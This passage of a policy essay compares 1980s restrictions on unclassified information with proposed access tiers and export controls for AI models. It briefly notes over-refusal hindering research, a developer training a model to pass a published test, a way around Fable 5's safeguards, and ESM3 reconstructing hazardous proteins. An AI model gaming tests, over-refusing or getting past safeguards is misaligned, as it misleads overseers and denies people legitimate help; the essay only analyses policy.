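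The program became public because a librarian objected to it. In June 1987 an FBI agent visited a Columbia University library and asked staff to watch for readers hostile to the United States. The librarian told the American Library Association, which took the matter to the *New York Times*, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *New York Times Exposes FBI Library Awareness Program*. The paper ran the story on its front page on 18 September.

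The Los Angeles Times' *Libraries and Gumshoes* reported that two FBI agents asked a UCLA librarian about a Russian student who had spent a month in Los Angeles and photocopied a great deal. They told her that helping was her patriotic duty and that they would keep her answers secret. She gave them no information, because the university had a confidentiality policy and she did not recognize the student's photograph. In June 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Suit Seeks Data on Library User Probes by FBI* reported that, according to two groups that had sued for the program's records, agents elsewhere had asked about people with "East European or Russian-sounding names".

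The FBI had no power to make librarians do any of this, and its spokesman said that whether to help was "up to them". But laws in 38 states and the District of Columbia protected the privacy of library users unless a court order or subpoena required disclosure. A clerk at UCLA who printed out the student's borrowing record would have broken California law. An agent with evidence against a particular person could still seek a court order, so the laws mostly blocked general requests about readers nobody had reason to suspect.

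Congress held several hearings on the program in 1988. At a House hearing on 20 June, Duane Webster of the Association of Research Libraries said that 18 libraries had reported approaches, which contradicted the FBI's claim that the program was limited to New York. The bureau said in written testimony that its visits outside New York followed specific leads, but Henderson reported that librarians described general inquiries both in New York and elsewhere. On 13 July James Geer, who headed the FBI's intelligence division, told the House subcommittee that the bureau hoped to hear about cases such as an agricultural attaché asking for material on pulse power, a form of energy used in radar. On the same day the American Library Association's council condemned the program and called for its immediate end.

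#### Did it catch anyone?

Huber named two Soviet spies with ties to libraries, but credited neither case to a librarian's tip. In 1973 Anatoliy Andreyev, an intelligence officer who worked as a librarian at the United Nations, approached a civilian employee of the American military at a librarians' conference and offered financial help in exchange for documents. The other spy, Zakharov, was arrested before the FBI stepped up its work in New York. By most accounts the student he recruited had been reporting to the FBI, so the bureau did not need a librarian to find Zakharov. The program's critics said they knew of no librarian who had cooperated, but they might not have known, since agents promised secrecy and a librarian who helped would have had good reason to stay quiet. William Sessions, the FBI's director, called the program a small but significant part of counterespionage, but he did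 not publicly name a case that came from it.

A rough calculation shows that even with willing librarians, such a program would produce mostly useless reports. Suppose the 21 New York libraries that the FBI considered targets have 100,000 readers a year, of whom 20 are collecting for Soviet intelligence. If librarians report 80 percent of the collectors and, by mistake, 1 percent of everyone else, the FBI receives 16 useful names and about 1,000 useless ones, so fewer than 2 percent of the reports are useful. Librarians would make far fewer mistakes if they reported only people who behaved as oddly as Geer's attaché. If they wrongly reported only 1 reader in 10,000, there would be about 10 useless names. But most collectors would avoid behaving so oddly, and a foreign accent is a much worse sign because so many honest scientists have one.

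In November 1988 Sessions agreed to limit how the FBI dealt with libraries. The Los Angeles Times reported that the FBI would no longer go around a library's management, ask about people with foreign-sounding names or accents, or request circulation records. It would still contact libraries when it suspected hostile intelligence officers of using them.

Documents released a year later showed that the FBI had run checks on 266 people to find out whether Soviet intelligence was behind the criticism of the program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Checked on Critics of Its Library Probes*. A spokesman described the checks as minimal, but the FBI was still looking into Americans whose only connection with the matter was that they had objected to it. This gave other librarians a reason not to voice their own objections.

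### The bird flu papers

The FBI was trying to control who read material that was already public. In 2011, by contrast, the American government could act before publication. Two laboratories had written papers on changes that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led the group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The virus seldom infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

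The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. On 20 December 2011 NIH announced the board's advice to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government could only recommend this to the authors and the journals, *Science* and *Nature*. The editors took the request seriously, but *Science* said its answer depended on the government finding a way to give the missing details to responsible researchers who needed them.

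The American government had no practical way to share unclassified material with some people and withhold it from others. Suppose a health laboratory in Vietnam wanted to check poultry samples for the dangerous mutations described in research papers. If the government classified the papers, the laboratory's staff could not read them, since they would have no clearance. If it kept the details in a federal office and gave them out on request, the Freedom of Information Act offered no obvious ground for refusing the next person who asked. Export law generally exempted published research, so removing the methods from the papers to create a category between public and classified could bring those methods under export control. Anyone sending them to Vietnam might then need a license.

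Many countries were fighting the disease, so somebody would also have had to decide which laboratories were legitimate. A group of 22 people convened by the World Health Organization in Geneva in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up the legal arrangements for sharing the details quickly enough, and favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. Flu researchers were well represented at the meeting and had an interest in publication, but the group was right about the legal difficulty, which the American government had not solved either.

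The results were also not completely secret. Fouchier had described them at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and co-authors, reviewers, editors and board members had all seen manuscripts. Most of these people had good reason to be discreet, but a determined reader already knew that the work could be done and roughly how Fouchier had done it.

On 30 March 2012 the board reversed itself after reading revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions made it clearer that the altered viruses were less deadly to ferrets infected through the air than early reports had suggested, and the government had just adopted a policy for reviewing such research at an earlier stage. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to get the result they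 wanted. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the original worry was mistaken, and better evidence that the board no longer had a workable alternative to full publication.

#### The Dutch license

The only binding control in the episode came from the Dutch government, which held that European rules on exports with both civilian and military uses required Fouchier to get a license before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. He objected that this was censorship of basic research and at first said he would not apply, but he did, and the government granted the license in late April. Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in May and Fouchier's in *Science* in June.

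Erasmus challenged the licensing requirement in court. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether the requirement applied. Even if it did, officials could not limit a manuscript to selected readers. They could only block it or license it for journal publication, which would make it available to everyone.

### Where the three cases differ

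| | Supercomputers | Libraries | Bird flu papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already public? | No, but companies sold time on similar machines | Yes | Main findings known, full methods unpublished |
| Who held it | 65 machines in the United States, 6 of them at universities | Any library or buyer with a copy | Two laboratories, plus reviewers, editors and advisers |
| Who had to check | Universities, or the visa service and FBI | Librarians | Nobody had the job |
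| Authority | Grant contracts and visas | None beyond a request | Nonbinding advice, and a Dutch export license |
| Lawful way to admit only some people | Yes, centers already allotted time | No, and many states protected readers' records | None ready in time |
| Outcome | Unclear | FBI accepted limits | Full publication |

Restricting access could not work in libraries, as critics argued in 1987. The material was public and copies were widely available. The librarians asked to do the checking also thought it was wrong, and their refusal only made the system fail sooner.

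The attempt to restrict the bird flu papers is more instructive because it had so much in its favor. Few people held the details, the researchers were willing to discuss leaving them out, and even many supporters of open science accepted that the danger was real. The attempt failed mainly because there was no lawful way to share the details with selected readers. The Pentagon's power to withhold its own technical data, which came with a lawful way to give contractors access, has lasted much better. This comparison suggests that supporters of a narrow category should work out how to give selected readers access before asking anyone to withhold a paper.

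Even where access is easy to control, a restriction can be impractical if it covers too many people and items. The strict export licensing that two inspectors general proposed in 2004 and 2005 would have covered much ordinary laboratory equipment. Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service said universities would have to spend millions of dollars listing the equipment, finding out where students were born and studying who used what. The presidents of the National Academies proposed instead that the government clear foreign students for controlled equipment when it issued their visas or soon afterward. The Reagan administration had also wanted to use visas in 1985, but to keep people out. Under the presidents' proposal, the government would check each student once, and those it admitted could then use the laboratory like anyone else.

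A small group can sometimes restrict its own publications without any law. In the early 1940s *Physical Review*, a leading physics journal, withheld papers on nuclear fission to avoid helping Germany, and published them after the war. The authors and editors knew one another and shared a purpose, and the wartime bomb project soon took over the secret work. But the Congressional Research Service noted reports that Soviet scientists had seen the papers stop and inferred that the Americans were trying to build a bomb. Withholding papers can keep technical details secret even when outsiders notice, but it cannot hide that secret work exists.

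### Harm that nobody saw

The restrictions may still have done some good. If monitoring deters a visiting scientist from testing a weapons program on an American supercomputer, the log records only an ordinary comet simulation. A Soviet officer who stopped visiting libraries for fear that the staff were watching would not appear in any FBI arrest report. People who might have misused the bird flu methods did not have the full papers for several months in 2011 and 2012, and no one can know whether any of them would have tried. The absence of a known attack in later years does not settle whether publication was safe either, since such an attack may always have been unlikely.

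The harm from restrictions is nearly as hard to see. No one counted the foreign students who chose another country, or the biologists who avoided a subject because they had watched the bird flu dispute. Three disputes are also a poor sample of restrictions, because people hear about the ones that somebody fought. A rule that quietly kept a few dangerous drawings from the wrong buyers would not lead to hearings, lawsuits or editorials.

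The closest attempt to measure costs and benefits was a study of controls on goods. In January 1987 a National Academies panel, whose members included a former defense secretary and a former director of NSA, estimated that export controls had cost the American economy 188,000 jobs and $9 billion in 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, panel members questioned the Pentagon's claim that the controls saved billions in defense spending, and a draft of their report said that strict controls helped security only where the United States alone had the technology. Bryen rejected the panel's conclusion and called the controls "a very effective program". Company accounts provide at least some record of lost sales and jobs. For information, the best evidence would probably be the Soviet Military Industrial Commission's yearly records of which requests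 its collectors had filled. If requests for a particular kind of material went unfilled soon after an American restriction took effect, and collectors did not find it elsewhere, the restriction probably worked.

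## Proposals for a middle category for AI research

No government appears to have adopted a general category of AI research between classified and open. But researchers proposed several versions in 2025 and 2026, AI companies set up their own access tiers, and the United States government twice put AI models under export controls that worked somewhat like a middle category. These schemes differ mainly in whether they control a finished model, its training data, a research finding, or a customer's use of the model.

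### The export rule on model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model without its maker's permission. On 13 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, announced that companies would need a license to export some weights (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework*, 2025).

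The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The bureau considered the amount of computation a reasonable proxy for a model's capability. A company needed a license to send such weights to any country, and the bureau would presume that it should refuse, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule also covered some models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

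"Closed-weight" meant that the company had not published the weights, so a company could free its model from the rule by posting the weights online. Export law had long exempted published material because a license can no longer keep it from anyone. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because the bureau reasoned that hostile actors would not bother to steal them. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, criticized this exemption as a ratchet, since it would cover more closed models every time open ones improved.

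The essay is right about how the exemption works, but it is sensible for a control to shrink as its subject becomes freely available. The Corson panel's condition about other sources had much the same aim. The exemption for published weights was the more serious gap, because the company decided whether to publish, and publication is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse.

The bureau had asked for comments until 15 May 2025, according to Mince's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That month, under President Trump, it announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, during which companies could not be sure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote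 Access* (2026). The bureau formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), writing that the rule had "never been enforced". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed the entry for model weights and the provision on foreign-trained models.

The control on model weights therefore lapsed before anyone had to comply with it. Most of the rule concerned chips, so the protests are weak evidence of whether a control on weights alone could have lasted.

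Under its replacement, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a data center in any country if the center supplies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power, to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. This resembles the 1985 dispute over university supercomputers much more than the Poindexter policy, because the government is restricting access to computers rather than to papers.

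### Biological data and biological models

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposed a scale of Biosecurity Data Levels for data that could help an AI model do harm, with stricter controls at each higher level. Scientists would work on the hazardous data in "trusted research environments", secure computer systems where approved people can analyze data that isn't broadly available.

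If a university group wanted to train a model on data that links changes in a virus to how easily it spreads, it would apply to the people running the environment, bring in its code and train the model there. It would have to say where any data of its own came from and whether that data raised biosecurity concerns. If the data were hazardous enough, the group could not take the raw weights away, because someone might extract the data from them. The researchers' examples of working environments come from other kinds of analysis, so it is unclear how well the arrangement suits a large training run.

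In the bird flu dispute, the government had no way to let selected people use details that it withheld from everyone else. A secure environment would provide one, but a federal agency that held the data would still need a statute or an applicable exemption to refuse a FOIA request for them.

In *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biology questions, researchers recommended sorting biology questions into three tiers. AI developers would remove material in the first tier from training data, and their models would refuse to discuss it with nearly everyone. Verified scientists supervised by their institutions could ask about the second tier, except where it involved certain especially dangerous pathogens. Anyone could ask about everything else. The researchers proposed the tiers partly because models that refuse harmless questions hinder legitimate research. They acknowledged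 that other fields check users through their institutions but that nobody has done so systematically for AI biosecurity. No law requires developers to follow the recommendation.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary language have no concept of what a user intends and cannot refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model. One outside control is to choose who gets access. The options range from publishing the weights, to vetting each researcher, to letting customers use the model only on the company's own computers.

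Another proposal is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, but the review describes a case in which this failed. The developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, removed sequences that raised safety concerns. When testers gave the model fragments of known hazardous proteins and some structural information, it reconstructed the proteins in a large fraction of attempts. Officials who wanted to withdraw individual abstracts from databases in the 1980s would have faced the same difficulty, since a capable reader can often infer the missing material from what remains.

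### Research findings

Some proposals cover the research itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which a new international technical body would sort restricted AI research into "controlled" and "prohibited". The body could move the boundary as conditions changed, or when researchers or member states asked. Each country would probably enforce the limits through its existing regulators.

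*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments might check compliance with such limits. One option is to require high-risk organizations and researchers to submit their results to a government authority before publishing, so that reviewers, perhaps with the help of automated classifiers, can confirm that the work is not restricted. This goes well beyond the voluntary review of cryptography papers, which authors could ignore. The paper cites as legal precedents the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act, the law behind patent secrecy orders. Both laws keep work secret, and neither provides a lasting category of work that selected uncleared people may read.

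The same study concedes that researchers have no strong basis for predicting how a change in the way they build a model will affect what it can do. This problem is worse for AI than it was for jet engines. A reviewer may be unable to tell whether a manuscript is dangerous, and so may approve papers that later prove harmful or hold back many harmless ones.

Researchers could also limit publication by agreement among themselves. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure that separate evidence for a claim from the means of reproducing a dangerous ability. For example, a laboratory that claims its model almost never explains how to make a nerve agent could publish its testing procedure and overall failure rate, but show only vetted reviewers the few questions that elicited an explanation. Claims that affect decisions about releasing or regulating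 a model would carry stricter duties than early research.

*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) similarly recommends that a team that believes it has built a conscious system should generally keep the full technical details from the public, since others might copy the system and mistreat it. The team should share sensitive information only with vetted experts and authorities. Here too, researchers would decide what to withhold, without any statute.

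### Access tiers run by companies

Companies have gone further than governments in setting up tiers, though their tiers apply to the use of models, not to the research behind them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it generally because it could attack computer systems. It offered the model to a small group of firms through Project Glasswing, according to News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026).

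Its successors had two levels of safeguards. Mythos 5 was restricted, while Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public. The Straits Times, in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, described Fable 5 as a version of Mythos that the company had blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks.

For example, a hospital's security engineer might want to find weaknesses in her own network. The public model may refuse to write a working attack because it cannot distinguish her from a thief. Under such a tier, she gets a version that will help if the company accepts her hospital as a partner. If it does not, she cannot file a FOIA request, and a court is unlikely to hear her case, because a private company has declined to sell her something. The company may also change the tiers whenever it likes.

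A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can monitor how customers use it and cut off their access. Erich Bloch's 1985 plan for monitoring supercomputer users therefore suits a model reached over the internet better than it suited supercomputer terminals. This advantage disappears if the company publishes the model's weights, because users can then run their own copies.

### The letters of June 2026

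On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. He did not explain why. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws that were already known, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

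The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. By its own account, it had deployed the public model to hundreds of millions of people.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the legal grounds. Lutnick cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and another to require a license where an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service. Both powers already existed, but the department had not treated access to a model as an export before. In 1986, Stephen Bryen had wanted to control access to databases in much the same way but doubted that the law allowed it.

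On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Four days later he withdrew all the controls, after the company agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). For eighteen days, the government had barred foreigners from using two unclassified commercial products.

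OpenAI had meanwhile released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to "the government picking the customers".

### A framework that the public cannot read

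Ten days before Lutnick's first letter, Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished its framework for these reviews by its own deadline of 1 August, but it would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September OpenAI said it had submitted a powerful new model, Astra, for review. Companies do not have to publish the results or say that they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

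Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework under FOIA and sued. The government responded with 132 pages of records, which Marcus (2026) described as a very partial disclosure in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare, that it was still unknown which models the framework covered and whether companies could also share those models with foreign governments.

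*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, explains that the benchmarking is classified and that the director of the NSA determines which models are covered. In the Computer Security Act, Congress had taken decisions about unclassified civilian computers away from the NSA director. The framework is formally voluntary, unlike the NSA's powers under NSDD-145, but a company that has read Lutnick's letter to Anthropic may not feel free to decline.

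Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, reported that the framework leaves out open-weight models, perhaps because the administration wants American companies to build more of them to compete with China's. If so, the framework repeats the 2025 rule's exemption for a less defensible reason. The 2025 rule exempted weights that were already public, which it was pointless to control, whereas a review before release is the last point when control could still help.

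### Why some people want a middle category

The argument for a middle category is that the alternatives, publication and classification, are both crude. A company that publishes a model's weights gives them to everyone and cannot take them back. If the government classifies the model, hospitals, water companies and most university biologists lose access to it, although they most need it for defense. A tier for vetted users might let defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, which was the reasoning behind Project Glasswing.

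Evidence that ordinary access can do harm is scarce, as it was in the 1980s. CBS News reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use its Claude models for research that could have led to biological weapons. The account comes from the company, which could see the requests but probably not the scientists' intentions. It is still more direct than anything the Corson panel received about universities, because the company saw attempted use and not only what people read.

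Supporters also point to theft. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that Chinese companies with access to unreleased American models could use them to train smaller, cheaper ones, a technique called distillation, and so get around limits on chip exports. This is a strong reason to help companies secure their computers, but a weaker one for creating a new category of information, since a company that wants to keep its model secret can do so without one.

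The most distinctive argument for a middle category is that it could make AI research more open. A company now chooses between publishing a safety test in full, including the dangerous questions, and publishing nothing. If it had trusted outside reviewers and some legal protection for the material they received, it might show them the details and publish the rest. The disclosure ladder in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* relies on this idea. Whether companies would use the ladder this way or call everything sensitive depends on who checks their decisions, and nobody checks them under a voluntary norm.

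### The objections

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. A Semafor columnist remarked that the government has no secret methods for approving drugs or testing cars, and that secret reviews do not inspire confidence. He suspected that the White House had little to hide yet because the science of testing models is so young. If he is right, the case for publishing is stronger, since outside researchers are the people most likely to improve the tests. Officials could fairly reply that a developer might train its model to pass a published test, but this is a reason to hide the questions, not the standard.

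The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise objects to accepting powerful AI systems on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, a policy group, ask for more government and public visibility into how far companies have automated their own AI research. They also want to avoid any regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse to concentrate power in a small set of companies. A middle category could easily work against both aims, because it would give companies an official reason to withhold information and would favor the firms already inside it.

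*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, predicts fragmentation, exclusion and capture if governments and companies ration access by undisclosed criteria. The June letters provide some evidence of exclusion, since foreign engineers at Anthropic lost access to models they worked on. Capture is harder to establish, but Anthropic and the government had chosen June's trusted partners, and smaller competitors had no published standard to try to meet.

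Of the objections, the record since 1988 best supports the one about drift, which could happen in two ways in AI. First, the category may come to cover more subjects, because reviewers who cannot predict which findings matter will be inclined to include more of them. The draft treaty would expressly allow its technical body to move its own boundaries. Second, the controls may become stricter. The administration's review began as voluntary cooperation, but it uses classified benchmarks, and some lawyers already see it as working like a licensing system, as the title of Conner's article suggests. This tightening is not inevitable, since the June controls disappeared within three weeks.

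The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, proposes to limit drift by requiring disclosure whenever the government restricts a model, giving companies access to the courts, and letting Congress override the decision. Jerry Berman asked for similar redress in 1987. These safeguards protect companies better than researchers, who often would not know that a restriction affected them.

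### Classifying the most dangerous findings

Classification may work better for a small set of findings. Suppose a government tester discovers that, after a particular series of questions, a model gives complete and correct instructions for making a pathogen spread more easily. The government produced the finding, so the ordinary classification order already covers it. An official can describe the damage that disclosure would cause. Few people need the exact questions, and those who do, such as the company's safety staff, can get clearances.

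The usual objection that classification keeps scientists out is weaker here, because a tester can publish the scientific result (that the model failed, how often, and in what kind of test) while keeping the detailed method secret. Tech Policy Press makes a similar argument about the White House framework. It accepts that some technical detail should be classified but asks the government to publish the categories of ability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the procedure.

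Classification works badly for findings that belong to private companies. The current executive order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it would not apply to a company's discovery about its own model. Congress could pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act to cover such findings, but lawyers would probably challenge a ban on publishing private research as a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication that American courts rarely allow. They might find it harder to defend model weights as speech than a written description of an algorithm.

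*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* accepts that in a few areas, such as some research on biological weapons, the information is so hazardous that nobody should produce it. In such cases, a secrecy label is a poor substitute for a prohibition, since it permits the work and then tries to contain the result.

### One training method, four treatments

Findings about efficiency are harder to categorize than instructions for making pathogens. Suppose researchers at an American company halve the computation needed to train a model, from 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations to 0.8 × 10²⁶. A university could then do twice as much training for the same money, and a Chinese company short of chips could do as much training as if it had twice as many.

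The method would also weaken rules based on computation. The January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the model trained the old way, but not those of an equally capable model trained the new way. A data center that supplies a Chinese company with just under 12 million units of processing performance, the limit in the November 2026 rule, would in effect provide what used to take 24 million.

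| Treatment | Who decides | Legal basis | Who can read the method | What an outside safety researcher learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | The company | None needed | Anyone | Everything |
| Trade secret | The company | Trade secret law | Staff and chosen partners | Nothing, until a leak or a rival's paper |
| CUI-style label | A federal agency, using published categories | A new statute | People with an approved purpose | The method, if the rules admit her |
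| Classification | A federal official | Government ownership, a patent secrecy order or a new statute | Cleared people with a need to know | Nothing without a clearance |

Open publication lets other researchers test the company's claim and lets regulators know that their thresholds are out of date, but the company cannot take the information back. NSDD-189 would not protect the decision to publish, because the government did not fund the work, but the export exemption for published material probably would.

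The method would be a **trade secret** if the company did nothing except guard it. The law lets the company sue a thief, but not a rival that independently finds the same method. The company will therefore spend enough to protect its commercial lead, which may be much less than the country would want. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, discusses this problem. Meanwhile, the government may keep relying on thresholds that the method has made obsolete.

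How long the method would stay secret depends on how quickly others could discover it. To take invented numbers, if three rival laboratories each have a 5 percent chance of discovering it in any month, the chance that none of them has done so after six months is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40 percent. After a year it is about 16 percent. The real odds are probably worse for secrecy, because a rival who hears that costs have fallen will look harder. This suggests that any of the restrictive treatments would keep the method secret for months rather than decades.

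**A CUI-style label** would need its own law, because CUI does not cover a company's own copy of its secrets, just as it does not cover the contractor's own copy of its price list. If the company described the method to a federal reviewer, only the reviewer's copy could qualify as CUI.

If Congress passed a law requiring companies to submit any method that cuts training costs by half and to share it only with approved readers, a company would gladly keep the method from China but would not want to give it to approved American competitors. This problem did not arise in the 1980s because the agencies owned most of the reports they wanted to label. Companies would more easily accept a law that limited access to government reviewers and a few outside safety researchers. The method would stay roughly as secret as before, and the gain would be that the government and some independent people knew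 about it.

The threshold would also be hard to set. Ten separate improvements that each save 7 percent reduce the computation to 0.93¹⁰, or 48 percent of the original, which is slightly more than the single method saves. A law that covered only large savings would miss all ten, but one that covered 7 percent savings would include much of the ordinary published work in the field. The mosaic argument is correct about the arithmetic here, but it gives no workable limit.

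**Classification** would require the government to buy the method or, if the company applied for a patent, to issue a secrecy order. The company could avoid the order by not applying, and without a purchase Congress would then have to pass a law. Once the method was classified, the company could train with it only in approved buildings with cleared staff. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a similar arrangement planned for models trained on the Pentagon's own classified data, in accredited data centers that company employees could enter only rarely and with clearances. That suits a few military models whose data the government owns. For a method that could improve every commercial model, it would destroy most of the value, and other companies would learn not to mention their discoveries.

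In this example, the best approach is probably to keep the method a trade secret but require its owner to tell the government in confidence that the savings exist. This would need a statute but no new class of authorized readers, and officials could then lower their thresholds without knowing how the method works. If the finding were a way to remove a model's safeguards, the case for a trade secret would be weaker, because every company with a similar model would need to know about it.

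### What carries over from the 1980s

The information disputed in 1986 was mostly public already or came from the government. Readers could buy the NTIS abstract on turbine alloys, and labeling it sensitive could have ended that access. By contrast, much of the most advanced AI research is unpublished and owned by a few companies, so the public already lacks access to it.

In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, a "sensitive" label moved 170 out of the open and only 30 out of secrecy. Most of an AI company's internal research, however, starts out secret, so a category that let vetted outsiders see some of it would be a step toward openness. Critics in 1987 did not have to consider that case. For university research and for companies that publish their weights, a middle category would still draw mostly on open work.

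The practical objection, that access is too hard to control, is also weaker for unpublished findings. Librarians could not control copies already held by many libraries, but a company knows which employees have seen a training method. The objection is stronger again once a product is on sale. Dialog had no good way to sort its customers by nationality in 1986, and Anthropic, with far more customers, could not do so in June 2026 either. Controls on readers are therefore most workable before release, when the fewest outsiders can judge whether officials are using them well.

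Berman's demand for a statute matters more now. The Reagan administration could say that it was managing the government's own files, but an administration that wants to restrict a private company's research cannot. In June the administration had to rely on export powers that Congress had written for other purposes. The Edler decision suggests that courts may tolerate a control on unclassified technical data if the law limits it to a definite class of data and to people who know of a prohibited use. A rule for "dangerous AI research" would fail that test, as would Poindexter's "other Federal Government interests".

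Unpublished criteria are just as harmful when they apply to privately owned information. The database companies had to guess what Poindexter's unpublished policy required. AI companies may have seen the 2026 framework, but their customers, smaller competitors and outside researchers have not. Tech Policy Press has argued that a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether the government will review its model. Publishing the criteria would not reveal any company's secrets.

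Companies still give up more than the law requires. Mead apparently dropped the NTIS database after a visit from officials who had no power to require this, and OpenAI held back a model because the government asked. The pressure may be stronger today, because the June order showed that officials were willing to act and a handful of companies need the government's goodwill for contracts, chips and export licenses. A voluntary scheme for AI would need to let outsiders see what the companies had agreed to, so that people could tell whether the government was giving advice or orders.

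The distinction between protecting a system and restricting a reader still applies to AI almost unchanged. Helping a company protect its model weights from theft does not restrict any lawful reader, and few critics of the White House framework would object to it. The government could do much of this without deciding what counts as sensitive research. A law on the security of AI companies could also follow Section 8 of the Computer Security Act and state that it gives no one the authority to withhold information.

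Some lessons of the 1980s dispute now apply only to part of the AI field. Universities still publish AI research and admit foreign students, and their position is close to that of the scientists who wrote to the secretary of defense in 1985. A restriction limited to the few companies with the largest models would not affect universities, but one defined by subject, such as "methods that reduce the computation needed for training", would also cover a doctoral student's thesis, intentionally or not.
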